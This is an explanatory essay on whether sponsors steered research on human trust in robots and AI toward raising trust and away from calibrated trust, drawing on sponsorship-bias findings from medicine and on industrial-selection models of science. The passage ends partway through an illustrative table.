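# How Funding Incentives Shaped Research on Human Trust in Robots and AI

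## What calibrated trust is, and what it would mean for funding to steer research away from it

Researchers who study trust in automation examine when people depend on machines to act or decide for them, and whether they do so to the right degree. The field began in the 1980s, when engineers and psychologists watched operators run simulated industrial plants. It has since spread to cockpits, air traffic control, robots and AI systems, and armed forces, companies and public research agencies have all funded parts of it. Researchers usually say their goal is calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how well a system works. Yet in many studies they examine only how to make people trust a system more. One possible explanation is that sponsors who want people to use their systems have shaped what researchers look for. Testing that explanation requires precise definitions of calibrated trust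 and of what it would mean for sponsors to shape research.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Many later studies borrow their definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. They define trust as the attitude that a system or another person will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and risk. Earlier authors had used the word for an expectation, a willingness to become vulnerable, or the state of being exposed to what someone else does. Lee and See sorted these meanings with a standard scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust, as an attitude, is therefore distinct from reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it.

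People's trust in a machine does not always determine whether they use it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because switching it on would take too long. People also weigh their trust in the machine against their confidence in themselves, so someone with little faith in an aid may still use it if they have even less faith in their own skill. Information can also change people's attitude without changing their behaviour. At a 1994 conference, Bauhs and Cooke reported that telling users about an expert system helped them judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) places this result among the first on calibration in computing.

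A system's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would make trust in it warranted. *Two Decades of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) lists reliability, robustness and transparency among them. A designer can change how much people trust a system without changing any of these properties. In one study that Lee and See cite, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and an informal one made it seem less so.

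For robots, the list of relevant properties is longer. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) describes work that divides trust in robots into a performance side, which covers whether the robot is reliable and capable, and a moral side, which covers whether it is sincere and ethical. An experimenter can count a robot's errors and compare the count with a user's trust, but can't count sincerity in the same way, so calibration has mostly meant matching trust to performance.

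Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See draw it as a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it, and undertrust (which they call distrust) below. They add two refinements that later authors often drop. Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in capability. If a system's accuracy falls from 95 to 65 per cent and the user's trust hardly changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is whether trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A pilot might trust an autopilot to hold altitude but doubt its landing mode, or trust it less as the weather worsens.

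### Where the ideal came from

Calibration was part of research on trust in machines from the start. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a literature review for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, traces the first experiments to Neville Moray's group in Toronto, particularly Bonnie Muir's doctoral work. Muir's 1987 paper made four recommendations for better calibration. Designers should make it easier for users to see how trustworthy the machine is, and should state its limits so that expectations stay realistic. The user should have more authority than the machine over how tasks are divided between them. When calibration is poor, someone should find and address the cause. None of these was advice to raise trust, although Muir did worry about losing it. A second paper, in 1994, warned that distrust is hard to undo and recommended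 introducing new systems carefully, so that early errors do not put people off.

Early experiments did find undertrust, which gave researchers a legitimate reason to try to correct it. In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray had operators run a simulated process plant and rate their trust in its automation. The ratings followed how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered them, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. A faulty display on one pump also lowered trust in that pump's control system, which was working properly, though the distrust did not spread to separate pumps.

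Three years after Muir's second paper, Parasuraman and Riley named both kinds of failure in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor badly and make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, usually because of false alarms. Designers tend to cause false alarms by forgetting how rare the fault is. If a fault is present in one check out of a thousand, an alarm that never misses it but sounds wrongly in one per cent of the healthy checks will give about ten false alarms for every true one. If an operator learns to ignore such an alarm, the alarm needs fixing, not the operator's attitude. Their third term, abuse, covers cases in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Responsibility then lies with the people who are often best placed to commission a study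 of why operators will not use a system.

Researchers soon took up the pairing of misuse and disuse. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, opens with it. Lee and See, who worked under a National Science Foundation grant, gave real cases of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot until it crashed the aircraft, and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its navigation system failed and the crew did not step in. Operators at paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See's advice to designers begins with the sentence that best states the ideal: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They also suggested that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes serve better than a more capable one, if users could understand when to rely on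 it.

By the early 2000s, researchers were already writing about both increasing trust and calibrating it, sometimes in the same document, so later funding did not introduce the language of increasing trust. Lee and See's review also repeats advice from work on speech interfaces about which speech parameters to choose "to maximize trust". Kelly and colleagues give their purpose as "facilitating and fostering human trust" in air traffic systems, but two pages later they say that neither mistrust nor complacency is desirable and that the aim is a correctly calibrated level. Sorting papers by such phrases alone would therefore misclassify some of them.

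Calibrated trust is also hard to measure, which is one reason researchers might avoid it. To call someone overtrusting, one needs a standard for how much trust the situation warranted. In 1993 Parasuraman and two colleagues found that people who had several tasks at once missed many failures of a highly reliable automated system, and readers took this as evidence of complacency. Moray re-analysed the case in 1999 and argued that a missed fault does not prove the operator trusted too much, because it is rational to look less often at something that rarely fails, and even a perfect schedule of looking will miss some faults. One would have to compare how often the operator looked with how often it was worth looking. Kelly and colleagues accepted the argument, which makes calibration much easier to endorse than to measure. Two decades later, Mehrotra and colleagues found that the field still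 had no single agreed definition of appropriate trust. A study that only measures whether trust went up avoids this problem, and a researcher might prefer it for that reason alone, regardless of who funds it.

### One hundred decisions

An invented example illustrates the difference between raising trust and calibrating it. A user makes 100 yes/no decisions with the help of an AI system that is right 80 times and wrong 20 times. The user sees each answer and either accepts or rejects it. Because there are only two options, the user decides correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, and incorrectly otherwise.

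At first the user accepts 60 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The user therefore makes 70 correct decisions, 60 by accepting right answers and 10 by rejecting wrong ones. The developer then tries two redesigns. The persuasive redesign adds a confident tone, a polished screen and a friendly voice, while the calibrating one shows the user the kinds of cases in which the AI tends to fail.

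| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | All answers accepted | AI errors caught | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 | 10 | 70 | 10 | 70 |
| Persuasive design | 76 | 19 | 95 | 1 | 77 |
| Calibrating design | 72 | 6 | 78 | 14 | 86 |

The persuasive design helped because the AI was usually right when the user disagreed with it. Of the 30 answers that the user rejected at first, the AI had been right about 20, so encouraging the user to accept its answers was bound to help on average. Cases like this are plausible. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid, even though the aid copied their own behaviour and performed as well as they did. When users are similarly reluctant to trust an aid that outperforms them, it is reasonable to fund and conduct research on how to raise their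 trust.

Higher trust is still the wrong target. Under the persuasive design, the user accepts 95 per cent of both the right and the wrong answers, and so no longer tells them apart. More persuasion could at best lead the user to accept every answer, which would yield 80 correct decisions, the same as the AI alone. The calibrating design exceeds 80 because the user still catches some of the AI's errors. But it adds only 8 acceptances to the starting number, so an experimenter who measured acceptance would rank it far below the persuasive design.

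The gain from persuasion also depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose it were right in only 60 cases out of 100 and users accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. The starting score would be 65, which the persuasive design would lower to 59 and the calibrating design would raise to 82. Acceptance would still rise under persuasion, so measuring acceptance alone would not reveal that decisions had got worse.

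The column of caught errors matters most for human oversight, in which people monitor a system and can detect its errors and correct or stop it. Persuasion improved the total to 77 but reduced the number of errors caught from 10 to 1. Where an uncaught error does much more harm than a needless rejection, the persuasive design could still be the worse choice.

Trust that matches a system's average accuracy is not enough, because it also has to vary with the case. Suppose a user learns that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and so accepts 80 of its 100 answers at random. The user will accept 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and correctly reject 4 others, ending with 68 correct decisions, fewer than at the start. This is why Lee and See wanted specificity as well as calibration.

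Real studies have tested both kinds of design. Lee and See report that more realistic imagery in a target-cueing display increased trust and reliance, and that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it came with detailed pictures. They also describe a signal-detection task in which brightness showed how reliable each source was, and participants gave the reliable sources more weight. Dzindolet's group found a similar benefit with combat identification aids, which help soldiers tell friend from enemy. According to Kelly and colleagues, student participants performed better when the experimenters told them under what conditions the aid was likely to err.

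Not every study of how to raise trust therefore counts against the field. A study that first shows undertrust and then corrects it is a calibration study, whatever its title. A trust-raising study in the narrow sense treats higher trust or acceptance as the desired result without checking whether it is warranted, and this is the suspicious kind.

### Four things "funding steered the field" could mean

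Suppose the company that sells the AI also pays for the research on it. Its money could affect the questions researchers ask, their designs and measures, their results, or how they interpret those results. Evidence for one of these effects does not establish the others.

The company might pay for a study of how to get acceptance above 70 but not for one on how users could catch more of the AI's 20 errors. Even if every study it funded were honest and competent, the literature would still contain more research on raising acceptance than on catching errors. This is agenda bias, the part of sponsorship bias (a systematic tendency for research to favour its funder's interests) that concerns which questions get studied. The best evidence for it would be calls for proposals on increasing acceptance that predate the resulting studies, along with a comparison group of researchers who worked on similar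 systems with other funding, or none, and asked different questions. Calls for proposals on calibration would be evidence against it.

A larger number of papers on raising trust than on calibrating it would be weak evidence that funding steered research away from calibration. Mehrotra and colleagues say that interest in calibration developed more slowly than interest in promoting trust, but they cite only one earlier work for this. Their publication count shows steep growth in the decade after 2012, but it covers only terms such as "appropriate trust" and "overtrust", so it cannot show calibration's share of all trust research. The reasons they give for the slow start are researchers' interest in the many dimensions of trust and the complexity of automated systems, and they do not list funding.

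The claim that funding steered designs and measures is a separate one, because researchers can set out to study calibration with methods that cannot detect it. If the experimenter shows participants only the AI's correct answers, the persuasive design looks better, with 95 per cent acceptance against 90, and overtrust cannot appear. An average trust rating can also hide overtrust. In *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) question what a designer can learn from a 5 on a seven-point scale, and argue that comparing trust with trustworthiness helps only if the experimenter has measured both. Supporting the claim about funding would require recording, for each study, whether the system ever failed, whether the study reported acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, and who paid. It would also require comparing funders, because weak designs may be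 just as common where no sponsor had anything to gain, given that questionnaires are cheap and an error-free system is easy to build.

The most serious accusation is that funding changes results, so that when two teams ask the same question in the same way, the sponsored team gets the answer that better suits its sponsor, perhaps because it ran several versions of the study and published the one that worked. Showing this requires matched studies, comparisons of registered plans with published results, or evidence of unpublished trials. It also requires deciding in advance which answer would suit the sponsor. The company in the example would like to hear that users trust its product too little, but an army whose soldiers rely too heavily on a faulty aid would want to hear about overtrust. A finding of overtrust might therefore suit the army while looking independent to outsiders.

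Finally, funding could slant how a paper interprets sound numbers. An author who found 77 correct decisions against 70 could truthfully write that the persuasive design improved performance and never mention that users caught 1 error instead of 10. The author could also call the 20 rejected right answers a trust deficit and leave out the 10 wrong answers that users accepted. Readers who do not know the funder could test for this slant by comparing each paper's results with its abstract and conclusion. If the gap between them widened with the sponsor's stake in the outcome, that would support the claim that funding affects interpretation.

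Even a clear difference between studies with different funders would not show that funding caused it. Researchers who already care about adoption may seek out companies, and companies may seek them out, in which case the researchers' aims came before the funding. The best evidence would come from researchers or laboratories whose funding changed while their subject stayed the same, with a record of the questions they asked before and after.

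## What studies of sponsored research in medicine and other fields have found

Since the mid-1990s, medical researchers have published hundreds of studies on how a sponsor's money affects research. Medicine suits this work because, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains, most reports of clinical trials declare who paid for them, and trials in one area of medicine are often similar enough to compare. Other researchers have asked the same questions about food, tobacco and gambling. The numerical results of these studies don't apply directly to experiments on trust, but their methods and the mechanisms they found are useful for judging whether funding has affected trust research.

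### How researchers measure sponsorship bias

Researchers gather studies of the same or similar questions, record who paid for each, and decide whether each result favours the sponsor's product. They then calculate a risk ratio:

risk ratio = (share of sponsored studies with favourable results) ÷ (share of other studies with favourable results)

A ratio of 1 means favourable results were equally common in both groups, and 1.27 means they were 27 per cent more common among sponsored studies. The 95 per cent confidence interval indicates how precise the estimate is. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

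*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* covers reviews of how artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 reviews without industry sponsorship. The risk ratio is 3/4 divided by 1/23, or 17.25, but with so few sponsored reviews the confidence interval runs from 2.34 to 127.29. The 23 included 13 reviews whose authors had not disclosed their funding. Without those, one of the remaining ten reviews was favourable and the ratio fell to 7.5, so decisions about how to treat undisclosed funding can change the result a great deal.

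Many studies instead report an odds ratio, which compares groups by their number of favourable results for each unfavourable one. When favourable results are common, an odds ratio can make a modest difference look large. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92 per cent) and in 85 of 106 funded by industry together with others (80 per cent). The odds ratio is 2.9, but the risk ratio is only 1.15.

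### The Cochrane review

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled studies of this kind for Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. It updated an earlier review and included 75 papers, which together compare more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. Each ratio is based on the papers that measured the relevant outcome.

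| Outcome compared | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

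If half of all independent studies had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would imply about 64 per cent for sponsored ones, a real but moderate difference. *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop at which the Cochrane co-author Lisa Bero spoke, gives the difference as "about 30 times more likely", presumably a slip for 30 per cent. The interval around the figure for harms is too wide to support much of a conclusion either way. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

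Lundh and colleagues also checked whether sponsored studies were less rigorous. Standard risk-of-bias checks cover, for example, whether researchers allocated patients at random, whether anyone could foresee the next patient's group, and whether patients and doctors knew who was receiving which treatment (blinding). Sponsored studies did better on blinding and as well as the others on the remaining checks. Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsored studies have an industry bias that these checks cannot explain. The checks do leave a difference unexplained, but the ratios alone do not show that it is bias, because companies may test different products than other funders do.

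### Whether sponsors simply back better products

A manufacturer has good reason to pay for trials of drugs that it expects to work. If it judges well, its trials will succeed more often even when everyone involved is impartial. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, tested this explanation by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. Wyeth, for example, paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, a competitor's drug, and Effexor came out ahead in 12. It came out ahead in only one of three trials with other funding.

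The method subtracts the comparison group's result before comparing funders. When the manufacturer of the antidepressant paroxetine sponsored the trial, the drug helped 47 per cent of patients, compared with 31 per cent on placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. In trials without that sponsorship, the figures were 25 and 23 per cent, a difference of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for paroxetine and placebo is therefore 14 points. Across 509 published trials, Oostrom estimated that a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its maker was involved.

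The objection was still partly right. Companies tested more effective drugs than other funders did, and they also chose weaker drugs for comparison. Earlier studies that ignored both facts had not separated them from the effect of sponsorship. Timing might also matter, since a new drug may have won approval through lucky results that later trials do not repeat. But when Oostrom looked only at trials published after approval, the estimated effect of sponsorship fell by just 15 per cent.

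Lundh and several colleagues have since published a closer comparison, *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023). They used 264 meta-analyses, each of which pools trials of a similar question, and compared the treatment effect in commercially funded trials with the effect in other trials within the same meta-analysis. They reported the comparison as a ratio of odds ratios, where a value below 1 means that the commercial trials made the treatment look better. The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, so they found no clear effect of commercial funding.

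The average combined two groups of studies with different results. The ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17) in studies that recorded only whether funding was commercial. It was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an exaggeration of about 12 per cent, in studies that assessed the risk that the funder had influenced the trial. Nejstgaard and colleagues had planned this split in advance but still called for confirmation, which a larger project may provide. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues assembled 4,936 trials and reported a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) from the largest study in their database. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a study of cardiovascular trials, reports a ratio of 1.01, but only 12 per cent of its trials lacked industry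 funding, so it could easily have missed an effect.

These results conflict with Oostrom's less than they seem to. Oostrom recorded which company had a stake in which drug, and found the largest effect, 83 per cent, when industry had funded the trials on both sides of the comparison. Two rival manufacturers want opposite results from the same pair of drugs. Sorting trials only into commercial and non-commercial puts the rivals in one group, where their biases may partly cancel. Knowing which result a funder wanted is therefore much more informative than knowing what kind of organisation it was.

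Companies often run their trials well, which is a fair defence against the charge of sloppy work. Besides the better blinding, there is evidence that they post results more often. In *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues (2025) cite a sample of protocols from 2012 in which 84 per cent of industry-sponsored trials had results in a public registry, against 16 per cent of trials that investigators had sponsored themselves. Careful conduct does not explain the favourable results, because better blinding should reduce exaggerated effects. Nor does it ensure that a trial compares a drug with a suitable alternative.

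### How a sponsor can get a better result

Researchers choose a trial's comparator before they collect any data. Hróbjartsson and colleagues explain that a trial will overstate a drug's relative benefit if patients in the comparison group receive too low a dose of the rival drug. Too high a dose will worsen the rival's side effects and make the new drug look safer by comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials used a placebo, another drug from the same company, or the same drug at a different dose. A placebo is often appropriate, but a trial of this kind cannot show whether the new drug beats the best existing one, even if it passes every check on randomisation and blinding.

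Researchers can also change a trial's main outcome after seeing the data. A trial may measure pain, sleep, mood and other outcomes at different times, and some will improve more than others by chance. Researchers can then present the one that improved most as the outcome they had planned to test. According to the National Academies' account of Bero's talk, she and her collaborators compared internal company documents with the published record for gabapentin, a drug that its maker had tested for nerve pain. In some papers, a statistically significant outcome had replaced the original main outcome. The company had left seven of 19 trials unpublished. Lundh and colleagues found no general difference between funders in selective outcome reporting, so the gabapentin case does not establish how common the practice is. But the practice is easy to undercount because readers can seldom detect it from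 the paper alone.

Selective publication can make sponsored and independent results differ even when every published trial is accurate. Suppose a company runs ten trials and five favour its product. If it leaves two of the five unfavourable trials unpublished, readers will see five favourable results out of eight, or 62.5 per cent. An independent group with the same success rate that published all its trials would report 50 per cent favourable results. The risk ratio is 1.25, close to the Cochrane figure. Checking the eight published trials could not reveal the cause.

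Oostrom found that selective publication explained most of the sponsorship effect for psychiatric drugs. Adding unpublished trials to the analysis reduced the effect, while differences in dose, length of trial and type of patient explained little of it. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Other practices changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decline. According to Hróbjartsson and colleagues, when disappointing trials go unpublished, it is mostly because investigators or sponsors never submit them, and journals reject relatively few. Academic researchers leave trials unpublished too, so the practice creates sponsorship bias only if sponsors are more selective than others, or selective in a particular direction.

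Authors can then frame the conclusions more favourably than the results warrant. The Cochrane ratios for results (1.27) and conclusions (1.34) are too close to show this by themselves. The ratio for agreement between results and conclusions, 0.83, is better evidence, but it comes from only six papers. In nutrition, *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) classified the conclusions of 500 papers on eating meat and health. Conclusions were favourable to meat in 75 per cent of studies with meat-industry funding (47 of 63) and 10 per cent of independently funded ones. But the studies covered different meats, diseases and designs, and those with industry ties had lead authors in the United States far more often. Some of the difference may therefore come from what the researchers studied rather than how they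 described it.

### Choosing the question

A sponsor can influence the literature before anyone designs a study, by deciding what to pay for. Alice Fabbri and colleagues examined this in a 2018 scoping review, which maps existing research without pooling it into a single estimate. They searched for studies in any field and excluded those that dealt only with methods, results or conclusions. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises their findings from 36 articles on industries including drugs, food, tobacco, alcohol and mining.

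In 19 of the articles, researchers counted research topics by sponsor. Companies tended to favour work on things they could sell. Medical companies funded research on drugs and devices, while food companies funded more research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, than on whole diets. Counts like these show a pattern but not its cause. Philosophers of science have shown with formal models that a company can produce such a pattern just by choosing among honest proposals.

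Seven articles drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, which makes them better evidence of intent. They show companies setting research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits, then promoting those agendas through conferences and committees. The National Academies proceedings describe the Center for Indoor Air Research, which five tobacco companies funded. Its peer-reviewed projects dealt with subjects such as carpet fumes and whether office plants improved the air, and none focused on second-hand smoke. The center did fund work on second-hand smoke, but without peer review, and this work appeared in court cases. Most companies never have to release such documents, so the industries in these seven articles may not be typical.

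The other ten articles used surveys and interviews. Researchers with industry money tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses. Researchers disagreed about whether industry should help set agendas, and their views tended to match whether they had accepted its money. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that people may not notice outside influences on their own choices. It also cites authors who found that commercialisation had not significantly skewed university research, so the wider literature is less one-sided than the scoping review might suggest.

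Fabbri's group has also studied food companies directly, but could analyse only two, Coca-Cola and a Mars research centre, because the others disclosed too little. About 40 per cent of the funded projects concerned physical activity, and about 10 per cent concerned highly processed food. Exercise does affect health, and the individual studies may have been sound, but a reader who relied on them would learn much more about exercise than about how soft drinks contribute to obesity.

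### Which routes could operate in trust research

Sponsors' influence on which questions get studied is the easiest finding to apply outside medicine, because researchers can measure it by counting topics, without comparing drug trials. According to Bero, gambling companies have tended to fund research on the psychology and genetics of people who become addicted, which draws attention away from the games. A technology company could likewise fund research on why some users distrust its system and none on how the system fails.

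Trust experiments usually compare a system with another version of it or with users working without it. A researcher can make a redesign look effective by comparing it with an unusually poor interface, much as a company can test its drug against too low a dose of a rival. Trust researchers probably also have more choice of outcomes than medical researchers do. In Oostrom's data, 85 per cent of the antidepressant trials reported the same depression scale. Trust researchers can choose between questionnaires, acceptance rates, correct decisions and the number of errors that users catch, and the same design can score well on one of these and badly on another.

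Selective publication could work the same way in trust research but would be much harder to prove. Oostrom could include unpublished drug trials because others had searched registries, obtained regulators' files and requested data from companies. No regulator collects reports of trust experiments. Unless researchers registered their plans or kept accessible records, an outsider can't tell whether a laboratory ran only the study it published or ran several and published the best one.

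The idea of a "favourable" result is the hardest part to apply to research on trust in robots and AI, because a rise in trust may not be a good result, whereas a patient's recovery is good whoever paid for the trial. Trust researchers could follow Teimouri and colleagues, who defined favourable, unfavourable and mixed conclusions in writing and classified each paper before they knew its industry ties. Hendlin et al. (2019) similarly sorted articles on tobacco harm reduction, the policy of moving smokers to less harmful products, by whether the authors supported it. Articles without industry funding were evenly divided, while industry-funded ones strongly favoured the policy.

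For trust research, coders could record whether a paper recommends more trust or wider use, and separately whether its authors showed that people trusted the system too little. A recommendation without that evidence would count as favourable to a sponsor who gains from adoption. Coders would need a different rule for a sponsor who wants reports of overtrust.

Researchers would also need to choose the comparison group carefully. In the Cochrane analysis of efficacy, the studies without industry sponsors mostly had government or non-profit funding, and medical researchers often treat such studies as the neutral baseline. Oostrom focused on companies partly because their financial incentives can be tied to a particular drug. But governments have interests too, and *How governments influence public health research* warns that their involvement can draw research away from normal academic practice.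 In trust research, the government funder may be a defence ministry that plans to use the robot, or an agency tasked with getting industry to adopt AI. Comparing such studies only with company-funded ones could show no difference even if both kinds of sponsor had influenced researchers in the same direction.

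## How funding can redirect a field without corrupting any researcher

A sponsor can get the kind of result it wants without persuading any researcher to produce it. If researchers already disagree about methods, the sponsor can fund more work by those whose methods suit it. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call this industrial selection. They use a case from the history of medicine and a computer model to argue that it can mislead a community of entirely honest scientists. If they are right, funding could have changed what trust researchers study even if no funder ever told them what to find.

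### The heart-drug case

In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, so it seemed plausible that suppressing it would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, also warned that the drugs could make the problem worse. His group gave them only to high-risk patients and judged them by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead judged the drugs by whether the irregular beats stopped. Measuring this took days or weeks rather than years and cost far less.

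Drug companies mostly backed the second approach. They organised a conference on how the US regulator should evaluate the drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring cardiac deaths was "unreasonably expensive". Over the early 1980s the quicker measure became the default, even among researchers with no industry funding. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

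Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after starting to work with industry, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the drugs' danger. Holman and Bruner therefore blame the companies' choice of whom to fund more than any change in what researchers believed. After Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled the contracts. They didn't ask Winkle to change anything, so this counts as selection. But colleagues who heard about it had a reason to avoid the same tests, so in practice it may be hard to tell selection from pressure.

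A sponsor of trust research might prefer studies that collect a rating in one session to studies that follow people's decisions for months, only because the first kind is quicker. The sponsor would still end up favouring studies that cannot detect overtrust.

### How the model works

Holman and Bruner adapted a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. It contains 20 simulated researchers who can choose between two options. In the heart-drug version, the options are no treatment, which has a true success rate of 50 per cent, and the drug, which has a true success rate of 45 per cent. In each round, every researcher runs a series of trials of the option they currently believe is better. They then use their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to to update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

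The adapted version differs from Zollman's in three ways. Researchers vary in productivity, from 50 to 100 trials per round. They also vary in method, so the drug might appear to work 52 per cent of the time by one researcher's measure of success and 43 per cent by another's. The model draws these apparent success rates from a normal distribution around the true rate, and the variance represents how diverse the community's methods are. Finally, each round there is a 2 per cent chance that one researcher leaves and is replaced. The replacement starts with random beliefs but copies an existing researcher's method, and a researcher who runs twice as many trials as another is twice as likely to be copied.

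The sponsor funds every researcher whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin. In the main simulations the margin was 3 percentage points, so the sponsor funded anyone whose method gave the drug a success rate above 48 per cent. Because the true rate for no treatment is 50 per cent, some funded researchers could use methods that correctly rank the drug second. Funding only adds trials, either 20 or 100 per round, and never affects how a researcher measures success or interprets data.

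Even without a sponsor, communities with more diverse methods were less likely to settle on the better option, because some researchers used methods that favoured the worse one and then passed them on. Funding made settling on the better option considerably less likely still, and more funding had a larger effect. Funded researchers produced more of the data that their colleagues learned from and trained more of the newcomers. When everyone used the same method, the sponsor had no methods to choose between, so funding had no effect. The overall pattern held in both sparsely and densely connected communities.

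Holman and Bruner then added a public agency to their model that funded the most productive researchers, those who ran at least 75 trials a round. This made the community less accurate, because industry sponsorship helped researchers qualify for public money. A researcher who could run only 60 trials unaided would not qualify, but would reach 80 with 20 more from the sponsor. When the agency ignored industry-funded trials, its funding helped the community considerably. Many of the actual industry-funded heart researchers had also held public grants.

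### How far to trust the model

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the sponsor in this model can see exactly how favourable each researcher's method is, which no real company can. They suspected that this assumption was producing the result, so they built a version with 100 scientists in which the sponsor starts out ignorant and becomes more likely to fund those who report what it wants. Contrary to their expectations, the sponsor could still disrupt the consensus, and when methods were very diverse it could turn the community towards the wrong answer. It had to choose whom to fund at random half of the time, because otherwise it committed too early to scientists who had only looked promising. A sponsor can therefore steer the field even if some of the work it funds doesn't help its case.

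In this second model, researchers don't copy each other's methods, so the sponsor influences the field only by changing which experiments take place. The objection also seems weaker for trust research than for drug research, because a sponsor can tell from a proposal whether the experimenter plans to measure acceptance or how many errors people catch, without estimating hidden success rates.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also doubt that a public agency could reliably discount industry-funded work, because researchers disclose their funding so poorly. They simulated a funder that chose scientists at random. When it was the only funder, every simulated community ended up with the right answer. When it operated alongside the sponsor, communities drifted more slowly towards the wrong answer, though some never reached full agreement. They suggest that real agencies consider a lottery among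 proposals that have passed a quality check, but they want further modelling first.

None of these simulations can show that selection has happened in a real field. In *Networks and Values*, a survey of such models, Korf and O'Connor (2024) treat them as rigorous thought experiments. The models are most useful for answering a common defence of sponsored research, that a company may choose what to fund as long as it stays out of the research itself. Korf and O'Connor reply that the choice of what to fund determines which results scientists see, and those results shape how they judge later evidence. The sponsor's values can therefore influence research even when the company does not interfere in it.

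A sponsor could change trust research without anyone believing anything false. In the models, by contrast, the simulated scientists disagree about a fact, and the sponsor does harm by leading them to a false belief. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses a related practice, in which companies fund and share accurate and often high-quality research that still misleads people about important matters. The measure to follow in trust research is therefore the share of effort that goes into each kind of study.

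### An invented illustration

Suppose that half of all trust laboratories use a trust-raising design and the other half study calibration. A sponsor funds only the first half, which lets each of those laboratories publish 1.5 times as much as the others. In the next round, new laboratories replace the old ones, and each copies the design of a paper picked at random. If p is the current share of trust-raising laboratories, their share in the next round is

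p' = 1.5p / (1.5p + 1 − p)

The numerator counts trust-raising papers and the denominator counts all papers. If the share starts at one half, it rises to 0.75/1.25, or 60 per cent, after one round. The table also shows what happens if the design starts out rare, and if only a fifth of laboratories are replaced each round.

| Round | Half at the start | A tenth at the start | Half at the start, a fifth replaced per round |
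|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 14% | 52% |
| 2 | 69% | 20% | 54% |
| 3 | 77% | 27% | 56% |
| 4 | 84% | 36% | 58% |

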